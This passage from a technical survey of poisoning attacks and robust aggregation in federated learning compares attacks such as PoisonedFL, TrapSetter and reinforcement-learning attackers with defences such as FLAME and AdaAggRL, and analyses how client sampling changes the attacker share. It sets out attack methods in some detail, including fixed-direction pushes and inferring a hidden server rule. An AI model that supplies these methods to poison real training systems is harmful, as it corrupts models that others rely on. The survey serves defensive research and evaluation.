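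The targets included the clustering filter FLAME and MDAM, which averages the most compact group of $n - f$ momentum vectors. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three datasets and four shares of malicious clients (2% to 20% for FLAME, 5% to 30% for MDAM), calculated from the published results.

| What the attacker has | FLAME | MDAM |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and the honest updates | 81% | 63% |
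| The honest updates only | 75% | 54% |
| The rule only | 77% | 52% |
| Neither | 64% | 47% |

Knowing the server's rule added 5 to 13 points, and seeing the honest clients' updates added about as much. Even with neither, the attack did far better than Yang and colleagues' baseline, a distributed backdoor that averaged 16% against FLAME and 23% against MDAM. That baseline also splits its trigger among the clients, so re-tuning may not account for the whole gap.

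An attacker who knows the server's rule can also tune the attack to the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues designed an attack on centred clipping that makes the malicious client's update as long as possible without triggering the clipping. With a threshold of 10 and one malicious client among 50, this reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 66% to 64%. A version that ignored the threshold and made the update up to ten times as long reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Clipping shortens an update but still includes it in the average, so the attacker gained nothing by avoiding it.

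### Servers that hide or randomise their rule

If an attack depends on knowing the rule, the server can keep the rule secret. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, analyse a server that has several aggregators and draws one at random each round. They assume that each aggregator has one attack that harms it most, and compare three situations:

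- The server always uses one rule, and the attacker knows it and uses the matching attack.
- The server draws a rule each round, and the attacker knows the candidates and uses the attack that does the most harm on average.
- The server draws a rule each round, and the attacker doesn't know the candidates.

The DYN-OPT results on CIFAR-10 can illustrate the differences. Suppose that the server tosses a coin each round between the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The table shows the accuracy lost under each attack, in percentage points. (Averaging the losses from separate runs is only a rough guide to what a mixed run would do.)

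| Attack tuned to | Loss with trimmed mean | Loss with Multi-Krum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 19.8 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| Krum | 8.1 | 29.5 | 18.8 |

A server that always uses one known rule loses 19.8 points with the trimmed mean or 29.5 with Krum. If it chooses between them by coin toss, an attacker who knows both candidates uses the attack tuned to Krum and causes an average loss of 18.8 points. An attacker who has to guess between the two attacks causes an average loss of 14.3 points, though the loss is still 18.8 if it picks the one tuned to Krum. In this example, randomising reduces the loss by only one point compared with always using the trimmed mean, and secrecy reduces it by another 4.5 on average.

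The central inequality of Zhao and colleagues makes the same comparison in general terms. An attacker who chooses without knowledge can do no more harm on average than one who picks the best attack. An average can never exceed the maximum of the same values, so the inequality doesn't show how large the benefit of knowledge is.

They also prove that a server choosing its rule at random makes progress on average if it draws a resisting rule with probability greater than $a/(a+b)$. Here $a$ is the furthest that any defeated rule moves the model backwards, and $b$ is the least progress in the honest direction that any resisting rule makes under an attack. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, for example, the threshold is three quarters.

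A second theorem covers convergence. If malicious clients are always fewer than half of those sampled, the error falls to a floor proportional to the average of the candidates' robustness constants. That average can't be lower than the smallest constant, so this bound gives no reason to prefer random draws to the best single rule.

The experiments used 200 clients, of which the server sampled 20% per round, on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. Between 2.5% and 10% of the clients were malicious. The candidates were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with trimming. The attacks were those of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, each tuned to one candidate. Zhao and colleagues present the results as plots and report that:

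- the server with hidden candidates lost clearly less accuracy than a server with one known rule or with known candidates;
- a server that favoured rules whose output resembled an update from its own trusted data did better still;
- hiding the rule made little difference under attacks that don't use it, such as label flipping and ALIE;
- the advantage held for up to 1,000 clients and for several degrees of difference between the clients' data.

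Comparing known and hidden candidates is a good test of how much knowing them helps an attacker, since the server draws its rules at random in both cases. The third result fits the same explanation. However, the experiments didn't compare the tuned attacks with Min-Max, which did very well without knowing the rule in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

No attacker tried to discover the rule either. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker could identify a fixed hidden rule by trying different attacks, so they recommend random draws. But the server sends out the new model after every round, so clients can see how the aggregator changed it. In the first table of this section, an attacker that sends 0.65 sees the model move by 0.87 if the server used the trimmed mean, 0.70 if it used Krum and 0.90 if it used the median. If the attacker can see the honest updates, it can run every well-known rule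 on them and check which one gives the observed result.

That soon reveals the list of candidate rules, though not the next draw. With four equally likely rules, the chance that at least one hasn't appeared after 20 rounds is about 1%. Once all four have appeared, the attacker knows as much as one who had the list from the start. Secrecy protects the server for longer if the attacker can't see the honest updates or doesn't think to try the server's rules.

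### Servers that choose a rule to suit the round

A server can also pick the rule that seems best for the current updates. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) does this with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best in which circumstances. In each round, the server computes how much the updates vary in length, how well their directions agree, and how long their average is. The algorithm then chooses the mean, the median or Krum. Its reward is the change in accuracy on a small dataset held by the server, minus $\lambda$ times a penalty, which is 0.1 for the mean, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

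The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 5 of them malicious. In the standard attack, a malicious client sends an update about five times too long. In the stealth attack, its update has the average length of the honest updates in that round, which makes the first statistic useless. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Scenario | Mean | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
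| Very different data, standard attack | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| Moderately different data, stealth attack | 39.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Similar data, standard attack | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

FedStrategist was close to the best fixed rule each time, but parts of the paper's text don't match these figures. Haque and colleagues call Krum the clear winner in the third scenario, where it came last. They also write that a higher $\lambda$ makes the server more cautious, but it should make robust rules less attractive because they carry a larger penalty. The server chose the mean in 92% to 94% of rounds at every setting.

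In the stealth scenario, then, the server did well with almost no defense. Haque and colleagues argue that the model trained with the plain mean was compromised despite its higher accuracy, but they report no other measure of harm. The attack may have been harmless. They describe the standard attack as lengthening a client's honest update and don't mention reversing it, and an honest update of normal length wouldn't do much damage.

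The stealth attacker adjusts to the honest updates but doesn't respond to the server's choices. An attacker that did respond could use its five clients to change the three statistics until the server chose the mean, and then attack the mean. Haque and colleagues leave attacks on several statistics at once to future work.

The hybrid defence in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* applies every available rule to the current updates, so it doesn't have to predict which one will work. One version, Hybrid-R, tests each resulting model on 100 trusted examples and keeps the one with the lowest error. The other, Hybrid-NR, which needs no trusted data, treats the rules' outputs as if they were client updates and combines them with a final robust rule.

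In tests with 30 clients over 100 rounds, each defence used alone failed badly under at least one attack, while both hybrids avoided severe losses in most cases. The hybrids also held up when the attackers switched between two methods from round to round. The attackers followed a schedule fixed in advance, so they were dynamic but didn't react to the server. Because it runs several rules, Hybrid-R took 1.33 seconds per aggregation on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30 for Krum.

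The same paper then introduces TrapSetter, an attack designed to get past such a defence. In each round, an attacker works as follows:

1. It trains honestly on its own data to predict where the global model will go next.
2. It searches a two-dimensional grid of models around that prediction for the one with the lowest accuracy. One axis points against honest training and the other is random.
3. It sends the update that would move the global model to this "trap" if the server used the plain mean.

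Suppose four honest clients would each move a one-parameter model by 1.0, and the attacker has found a trap at −0.5. The attacker sends 5 × (−0.5) − 4 × 1.0 = −6.5, which makes the mean of the five updates −0.5. Real defences would reject such an extreme value, so each attacker draws its search radius and a scaling factor at random from set ranges.

TrapSetter searches directly for low accuracy, unlike attacks that maximise displacement. When 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious, it reduced accuracy under Hybrid-R by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks. Its advantage was consistent on Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of human movements, but less so on CIFAR-10. A larger trusted dataset made all the attacks less harmful.

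TrapSetter follows the global model from round to round but ignores which rule the server will choose. A fully responsive attacker would calculate which rule Hybrid-R would select for each possible poisoned update, then send an update for which even the best rule gives a bad model. Under the threat model, attackers can see all the clients' data, so they could try this by building a substitute for the server's 100 examples. The 5 to 15 points are therefore a lower limit on what adapting to Hybrid-R could achieve.

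Lee and colleagues tested their filter, FLGuard, against an attacker that could follow the server's changes. FLGuard retrains its models every five rounds, and they gave the attacker a copy each time so that it could run DYN-OPT against the current version. FLGuard lost 2.9 points of accuracy on FEMNIST and less than one point on the other datasets. This test was harder than those most adaptive servers have faced, although the attacker could vary only the strength of its updates and not the kind of direction they took. The attack that Zhang and colleagues tailored to EnCAgg could also choose its direction.

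## Experiments with attackers that plan over many rounds

A re-tuned attack is designed to do the most harm in the current round. An attacker who plans ahead may accept less harm now in order to do more many rounds later. Suppose one attack changes the model's error by +0.6, −0.4 and −0.1 over three rounds, because honest clients repair most of the damage, while another changes it by −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5. An attacker who considers only the current round picks the first, which raises the error by 0.1 overall, while a planner picks the second, which raises it by 0.6.

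### The attacker's decision problem

Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, write this choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions whose results depend on earlier ones. It has three main parts:

- The state is the current global model, together with the compromised clients that the server has selected for the round.
- The action is the set of updates that those clients send.
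- The reward is the rise in the training loss $f$ between this opportunity to attack and the next, including any repair by honest clients in between.

The attacker wants the largest total reward over $H$ opportunities. The intermediate losses cancel in the sum, which leaves

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1} \big[f(\theta_{\tau+1}) - f(\theta_\tau)\big] = f(\theta_H) - f(\theta_0),$$

so only the final loss matters. With $H = 1$, the attacker is back to optimising a single round.

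The attacker can observe the current model because the server sends it out. To plan, the attacker must also predict how the server and the honest clients will respond to each possible update. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregator, the learning rate, the number of clients, the fraction sampled and the number of rounds, but not the honest clients' data. If the server keeps trust scores or momentum, these are also part of the state, and an attacker that can't see them has to infer them.

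An attacker can also plan in a much simpler way, by committing to one direction at the start and never changing it.

### Why a constant direction adds up

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that earlier attacks do little lasting harm because their effects cancel out from round to round. The table shows how two attackers might move one parameter over six rounds when the server's aggregator weakens their updates.

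| Attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes direction | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Keeps direction | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.8 |

The first attacker does more harm in every round but has achieved nothing after six rounds. A test that measured one round at a time would still rank it higher.

To see whether real attacks cancel like this, Xie and colleagues measured the flipping rate, which is the fraction of parameters whose push changes sign from one round to the next. They used MNIST, the trimmed mean and one fake client for every five honest ones. Under STAT-OPT, the optimisation attack by Fang and colleagues, the rate was around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. Under MPAF, which pushes the model towards a fixed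 random model, the rate never fell below 35%. (MPAF has a constant target but not a constant direction, since the push on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter passes its target value.)

If an attacker makes a push of the same size every round and reverses its direction with probability $q$, independently of past reversals, the typical net total after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T(1-q)/q}$ pushes. Over 1,000 rounds, that is 39 pushes if the attacker reverses 40% of the time and 95 if it reverses 10% of the time. An attacker that never reverses has a net total of 1,000.

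The flipping could partly be a result of the model's recovery, so the measurements don't prove that it made STAT-OPT fail. STAT-OPT pushes against the honest updates, and the signs of those updates fluctuate once the model has nearly converged.

### How PoisonedFL works

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues built on this idea, keeps its direction fixed and adjusts its strength. The attacker controls fake clients, sees only the global models that the server sends out, and doesn't know the aggregator. It proceeds as follows:

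1. Before the attack, it draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter. These signs stay the same throughout.
2. In each round, it subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update from the last change in the global model. The remainder indicates how large honest updates are in each parameter, and the attacker copies these proportions.
3. It makes the poisoned update $c$ times as long as the last change in the global model, starting with $c = 8$. All fake clients send the same update.
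4. It checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If not, the server is probably filtering out the updates, so the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

The check in step 4 is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 would match the chosen signs by chance, with a standard deviation of 500. At the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use, 501,163 matches, or 50.12%, are enough for the attacker to conclude that its updates are getting through.

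In each round, PoisonedFL pushes as hard as it can in the chosen direction. Its planning consists of keeping the same direction across rounds. It never predicts a future state, so it doesn't solve the decision problem above.

### Tests of PoisonedFL

The experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. Training ran for 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Besides aggregators described earlier, the defences included norm bounding, which shortens updates above a set length, and FLCert, which trains ten models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote.

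Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL with seven other attacks. Five of these could see every honest client's updates, an advantage PoisonedFL didn't have. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, converted from the published error rates. Min-Sum is a variant of Min-Max that limits the poisoned update's total distance from the honest ones.

| Defence | No attack | Most harmful of the seven others | PoisonedFL |
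|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65.3 | 55.0 (DYN-OPT) | 10.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 39.0 (MPAF) | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 32.3 (MPAF) | 10.0 |
| Norm bounding | 65.0 | 10.0 (MPAF) | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 65.2 | 53.5 (Min-Sum) | 11.2 |
| FLAME | 62.5 | 56.7 (Min-Sum) | 19.9 |
| FLCert | 62.1 | 38.4 (MPAF) | 10.0 |
| FLDetector | 65.5 | 10.0 (Min-Sum and Min-Max) | 10.0 |

Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL did more harm than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. In six more it tied, with accuracy reduced to roughly random guessing. In one of the remaining two, the trimmed mean on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, STAT-OPT reduced accuracy to 30% and PoisonedFL to 46%. With 5% fake clients instead of 20%, PoisonedFL still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

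How far the model moved during training supports the explanation. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, the final model was 657 units from the initial one under PoisonedFL and at most 61 under any other attack. With FLAME, the distance under PoisonedFL was only 66. FLAME was also the most effective defence against PoisonedFL on Purchase, with 72% accuracy compared with 88% without an attack.

Results under norm bounding come closest to a controlled test of whether keeping the same direction matters, because norm bounding removes most of the difference in strength between attacks. A "Random" attack, in which fake clients send huge random vectors, had no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy (65.3%). PoisonedFL also chooses its direction at random but keeps it across rounds, and it reduced accuracy to 10.0%. The comparison is imperfect because PoisonedFL also copies the proportions of honest updates and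 all its clients push in the same direction, while the Random clients may have cancelled one another out within a round.

Changing more between rounds doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. PoisonedFL changes less than several of the attacks it beat, and adjusting its strength mattered only against some defences. When Xie and colleagues fixed the strength at a very large value, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can discard a client's whole update.

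A constant direction isn't enough to make an attack effective either. ALIE always shifts each parameter to the same side of the honest mean, but none of the eight defences lost more than about three points of accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. Its shifts may have been too small to outweigh the honest gradients.

### Defences aimed at a constant direction

FLDetector flags clients that depart from their own history. It classified all PoisonedFL clients as honest because they stayed consistent with theirs. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason for servers to use memory, but FLDetector's failure suggests that the benefit depends on how the server uses it.

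Xie and colleagues tried three defences designed for their own attack:

- One counts how often the signs in each client's updates flip and removes a group of clients with unusually few flips. It caught PoisonedFL, but not a version that reversed about 8% of the signs at random in each round and made those entries tiny, so that the reversals cost the attacker little.
- Another looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar to one another. Adding enough random noise to each fake client's update defeated it.
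- The last shortens the total change in the model at the end of training. This reduced the error, but it remained high because the direction was still wrong.

SafeguardSGD checks directly for a steady push, unlike the first two defences. It adds up each client's gradients, and small random reversals would barely change the sum. Xie and colleagues tested neither SafeguardSGD nor client momentum, the other remedy with a proof against accumulated bias. Both proofs assume similar data on all clients, so they don't show whether either defence would work in these experiments, where most datasets were unevenly divided. Independent tests of PoisonedFL are hard to find.

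### A slow push combined with a sparse one

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, tested a multi-round attack against momentum. Their attack has two parts. The slow part, ALIE, shifts every parameter slightly. The sparse part applies a larger shift, 1.5 standard deviations, to a small set of parameters to which the network is especially sensitive. The attacker finds these with a pruning algorithm, which identifies the parameters a network can least do without.

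With 5 malicious clients out of 25, the ALIE formula gives a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. A larger shift in every parameter would be easy to detect. In a test of ALIE alone, Multi-Krum always selected the malicious updates at a shift of 1.0 but never at 1.5, where accuracy returned to 87%. However, if the attacker shifts only 0.5% of parameters by 1.5 and the rest by 0.25, and all parameters have the same spread, the poisoned update's distance from the honest mean grows by just 8%, which distance-based rules are unlikely to detect.

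The clients in these experiments trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and sent momentum vectors with $\beta = 0.9$. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight aggregators: Bulyan, centred clipping, the median, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, and two versions of GAS, which splits updates into pieces and filters by piece. The averages are calculated from the published results for each rule, which are means of three runs.

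| Attack | Strength | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| ALIE (slow part only) | fixed | 64.0 | 46.8 |
| Min-Sum | re-tuned each round | 50.2 | 32.9 |
| Min-Max | re-tuned each round | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Two-part attack | fixed | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Two-part attack | slow part re-tuned each round | 39.3 | 16.3 |

When clients held similar data, the slow part alone lowered accuracy by 24 points, and adding the sparse part lowered it by another 25. Re-tuning the slow part did no further harm on average. Özfatura and colleagues describe the re-tuned version as the strongest attack on similar data and report averages of 37.2 for it and 42.1 for the fixed version, but their results for the individual rules don't produce that difference. When clients held different data, the fixed version did more harm than the re-tuned one. The researchers found that the sparse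 part then often used up most of the distance limit set in the re-tuned attack, which left less for the slow part.

The attackers in the main tests could predict honest clients' gradients. Özfatura and colleagues report that attackers who used only their own data did equally well.

They also found a weakness in centred clipping, which had done well against ALIE in earlier work. Accuracy was 82% when ALIE shifted parameters by 0.25 standard deviations, but 50% when it shifted them by 1.0. Clipping shortens the malicious deviation without changing its direction. At the larger shift, the clipped deviations in successive rounds were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.97), so their effects added up, as in PoisonedFL. The drop in accuracy doesn't contradict the convergence proof, because these tests exceeded the proof's 10% limit on malicious clients.

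As with PoisonedFL, independent tests of the two-part attack are hard to find.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues had already tried to solve the decision problem itself in 2022. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each state. A policy needs far more trials than one training run can supply, so the attacker practises in a simulator:

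1. For the first 100 rounds, the malicious clients behave honestly. The attacker uses changes in the global model to reconstruct images that resemble the honest clients' data.
2. It builds a simulated server and simulated honest clients from these images and its own data, and trains a policy on them. This starts at once and continues until round 400.
3. From round 100, the malicious clients attack with the latest policy.

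A policy that chose millions of numbers in each round would be too hard to learn, so the attacker simplifies both the state and the action. The state consists of the model's last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients selected. The action is three numbers: how many steps to search for a worse model, how much weight to give to resembling honest updates, and how large to make the poisoned update.

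In the default set-up, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server sampled 10 clients per round for 1,000 rounds. On MNIST, the learned attack quickly reduced accuracy to about 10% under Krum and to about 50% on average under the median with clipping. The other attacks tested, including STAT-OPT, did less harm, although some of them could see honest updates. In one run, the server happened to select five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack. It soon recovered under the other attacks but stayed low under the learned one, which Li and colleagues attribute to the learned attack's longer planning horizon.

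That may be right, but the learned attack also searches directly for models with a high loss, which none of the other attacks tested did in the same way. A fairer test of planning, which the experiments don't include, would train the same attacker, with the same three numbers, to maximise the loss after a single round.

### A defence that compares clients with their own past

AdaAggRL is a defence that also uses reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, start from the idea that an honest client trains on the same data throughout, so images reconstructed from its updates should look similar from round to round. In each round, the server does the following:

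1. It reconstructs 16 images from each selected client's update.
2. It compares them with images reconstructed from the same client's earlier updates, and compares both sets with the average of all participating clients.
3. A learned policy decides how much weight to give to these three similarities and to a measure of how well the reconstruction worked. It also sets a threshold.
4. The server excludes clients that score below the threshold. It keeps a count for each client that rises by one when the client fails and falls by one when it passes, and gives clients with a higher count less weight.

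The experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ran for 500 rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The five other defences were Krum, the median, norm clipping, the median with clipping, and FLTrust.

| Dataset | Learned attack: best of five other defences | Learned attack: AdaAggRL | Three other attacks: AdaAggRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 73.0 | 96.6 | 96.4–96.6 |
| MNIST, uneven | 49.0 | 95.6 | 96.0–96.2 |
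| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0 | 83.4 | 84.0–84.1 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 24.0 | 87.9 | 87.8–88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5 | 75.3 | 74.5–75.8 |

AdaAggRL did almost as well against the learned attack as against simpler ones. The figures for the other defences may be imprecise. Several accuracies under the learned attack, such as 0.0312, 0.0938 and 0.1563, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests they come from as few as 32 test images. Most of the gaps are too large for such a small sample to explain.

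More importantly, Wang and colleagues state that malicious clients know the model structure, loss function, learning rate and other key parameters, but not whether the attacker's simulator included AdaAggRL or whether its policy was retrained when the server adopted this defence. Training against Krum, for example, would not have rewarded a policy for making a client's reconstructed images look stable. So the results don't show how AdaAggRL would perform against a planning attacker that knows about it. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and suggest one in which the attacker optimises its update while keeping its apparent data stable.

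A consistent attacker might manage this without any training. Wang and colleagues observed that a malicious client's reconstructed data can remain consistently different from normal data, which makes the client look trustworthy when the server compares it only with its own past, so they added the comparisons with the average. The published comparison doesn't include PoisonedFL, which would be an obvious test because its direction is constant. It also omits label flipping, another obvious test, since the server compares the features of reconstructed images and not their labels, and a client that flips labels can train on ordinary images.

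*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) trains the defence against simulated reinforcement-learning attackers before deployment, and the defence keeps adapting afterwards. The method provably converges to a first-order equilibrium, which roughly means that small changes to a strategy bring little further gain. This guarantee doesn't rule out a very different attack that does much better.

### When a learned attack fails

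A learned attack that succeeds reveals a weakness in the server's defence, but one that fails does not prove the defence is strong, because training may have missed an attack that would work. An untested attack can do much more damage than the tested ones. On CIFAR-10, models trained with Multi-Krum kept at least 55% accuracy against seven attacks, five of which could see all the honest updates, but PoisonedFL, a simple attack with less information, reduced accuracy to 10%.

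A learned attack can fail because its simulator is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that an attacker who plays the best policy for its simulator loses, compared with the truly best policy, at most an amount of the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,\delta\,\sqrt{H},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the honest fraction of clients and $\delta$ is the error in the attacker's picture of their data. The first factor is 4 when 80% of clients are honest and 19 when 95% are. Planning four times as far ahead doubles the bound. The proof assumes plain averaging, full participation and a bowl-shaped loss, so it doesn't cover robust aggregators, and it says nothing about a simulator with the wrong aggregator.

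It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the simulator, which may not happen if training is limited. Li and colleagues found that longer training usually gave better attacks, but progress was unstable and the latest policy was not always the best so far. If one training run in ten finds a policy that breaks a given server, a researcher who trains once will miss it 90% of the time, and one who trains five times will miss it 59% of the time. Reducing this to 4% takes about 30 runs.

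The choice of actions also limits which attacks an attacker can discover. However long the training lasts, an attacker who controls only three numbers can't discover PoisonedFL, because no setting of those numbers produces a fixed random direction.

The attacker's reward may also differ from the harm that researchers report. Li and colleagues reward a rise in loss but report accuracy. If a classifier with ten classes is right about 90% of images with near certainty, and gives the correct label a probability of one in a billion on the rest, its average loss is about 2.07, compared with 2.30 for random guessing. The attacker would get nearly as much reward for this model as for one that guesses at random, but a reader who saw only the 90% accuracy would conclude that the defence had worked.

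## Calculations of how client sampling changes the attacker share

The active attacker share varies from round to round even if the attacker changes nothing, because servers usually train with a random sample of clients. Suppose that $M$ of $N$ clients are compromised and the server draws $n$ clients at random. The number $X$ of compromised clients in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution:

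$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

The numerator counts the samples with exactly $x$ compromised clients, and the denominator counts all possible samples. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and 10 sampled, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Compromised clients in the sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 9.5% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 20.9% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

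In about 2.5% of rounds, attackers make up at least half of the sample, and the robustness condition gives no guarantee for any aggregator in those rounds. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one such round in 100 is $1 - (1 - 0.0255)^{100}$, or about 92%. The chance that attackers form a majority (six or more) at least once in 100 rounds is 33%.

Larger samples reduce the risk quickly:

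| Clients sampled | At least half malicious, per round | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.065% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| 41 or more | impossible | impossible |

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), 4 of 40 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round, so the attacker share in a round can range from 0% to 40%. By the formula, 30% of rounds contain no attacker, and there is a 7% chance that at least one of the 30 rounds includes all four. The attack can therefore differ considerably between two runs with different random seeds.

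*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) attributed large swings in accuracy on the attacked class to the number of malicious clients in each round. The results suggested that a model could recover substantially within a few rounds if that number fell far enough.

Simulation software can also introduce identity switching by accident, even when the researcher means to test a static attacker. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used the simulator Flower with a fixed proportion of malicious clients, but a client that was honest in one round could be malicious in another.

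### When clients come and go

The number of participants may vary as well. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, by Maric and Abbas, considers clients with unreliable connections, such as satellite links. Each client takes part in a round with probability $p$, independently of the others. A round is "exposed" if the malicious share among its $n_t$ participants reaches a threshold $\tau$. The probability of exposure, leaving out empty rounds, is

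$$P_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} P(n_t = k \mid n_t > 0)\; P(X \ge \tau k \mid n_t = k) ,$$

where the first factor comes from a binomial distribution and the second from the hypergeometric formula above.

Their main example has 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and a threshold of 0.33. The next table shows the results of their formula for several participation rates.

| Participation probability $p$ | Average number of participants | Exposed rounds |
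|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.03 | 6 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 24% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 16% |

(The paper gives 21% for $p = 0.02$, which agrees with the formula, but repeats that figure for $p = 0.03$, which doesn't.)

Exposure rises as participation falls, then declines when participation is very low. When almost every non-empty round has a single participant, a round is exposed only if that client is malicious, which happens 15% of the time. With three participants, one attacker reaches the threshold, and the probability of exposure is 39%. With four, it takes two attackers, and the probability drops to 11%. Maric and Abbas note that exposure need not rise steadily, although their simulations stop at $p = 0.02$, before the decline begins.

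Over $W$ independent rounds, the chance of at least one exposed round is $1 - (1 - P_{\text{exp}})^W$, which approaches 1 as $W$ grows. In practice, participation is often correlated between rounds, for instance when it depends on a satellite's scheduled passes overhead. This doesn't change the expected number of exposed rounds, but it can give the attacker several of them in a row.

### Attackers who choose when to take part

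Malicious clients may also show up more often than honest ones. If they take part with probability $p_B$ and honest clients with probability $p_H$, their expected share of the participants is roughly

$$\frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (N - M)\,p_H} .$$

If 30 of 200 clients are malicious and take part three times as often as honest clients, their share of participants rises from 15% to about 35%. To reach half, they need to take part 5.7 times as often. A device that is always available could take part that much more often than honest phones that join only when they are charging and on wi-fi.

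An attacker could do even better by joining only when few honest clients are present. A client that stays away sends no honest updates while it waits, unlike an on-off attacker's client. Maric and Abbas list several such strategies but don't test any of them in their reported simulations. The strategies also require clients to have some control over when they participate. If the server samples at random from clients that are always available, an attacker can refuse to participate when selected but can't choose when to be selected.

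### An exposed round is not a failed model

Exposure means that the assumptions behind a guarantee no longer hold in that round. The damage depends on what the attackers send, how much the honest updates vary and how later rounds correct the model. A threshold of 0.33 overstates the risk for the coordinate-wise median, which fails only when attackers reach half of the participants. At $p = 0.03$, attackers reach a third of the participants in 16% of rounds but half in only 5%.

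Maric and Abbas ran simulations in MATLAB but trained no model on real data. In one simulation, they used the median to estimate a vector of parameters over 300 rounds while malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 at $p = 0.30$ but levelled off near 0.01 at $p = 0.03$. They attribute the difference to exposed rounds. However, the run at $p = 0.03$ also had a tenth as many participants per round, which alone could raise the error from random noise about tenfold. A run without attackers would separate the two causes, but they don't report one.

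Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants removed the spikes in the error but slowed training, since about three quarters of rounds fall below that limit at $p = 0.03$. A round with exactly eight participants also still has a 10% chance of being at least a third malicious. Holding updates until eight had arrived kept the error low without slowing training. The delayed momentum aggregation of Otsuka and colleagues goes further by storing a vector for every client.

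### How clipping limits a malicious majority

Without some limit on the size of updates, one bad round can ruin a model. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* with an attack called shift-back. Compromised clients behave honestly unless they form a majority of the sample, in which case each sends the vector from the current model back to the initial one.

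In their first experiment, 5 of 20 clients were malicious and the server sampled 4 per round. By the hypergeometric formula, attackers have a majority in only 3.2% of rounds, and 2.4% of all updates are poisoned. The model still stayed stuck near its starting point, even though every client had the full dataset and the aggregator took a median over averages of small groups of updates. However, the attack requires the compromised clients to know when they have a majority.

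Their defence, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, has the server keep a running estimate $g$ of the gradient. It works as follows:

1. The server moves the model from $\theta^t$ to $\theta^{t+1}$ using $g$.
2. In most rounds, it samples a few clients. Each reports how much its gradient changed between the two models.
3. The server shortens any reported change that is longer than $\lambda = \alpha\,\|\theta^{t+1} - \theta^t\|$, combines the results with a robust aggregator and adds the output to $g$.
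4. With a small probability $\rho$, it instead asks a larger group for complete gradients and replaces $g$ with their robust aggregate.

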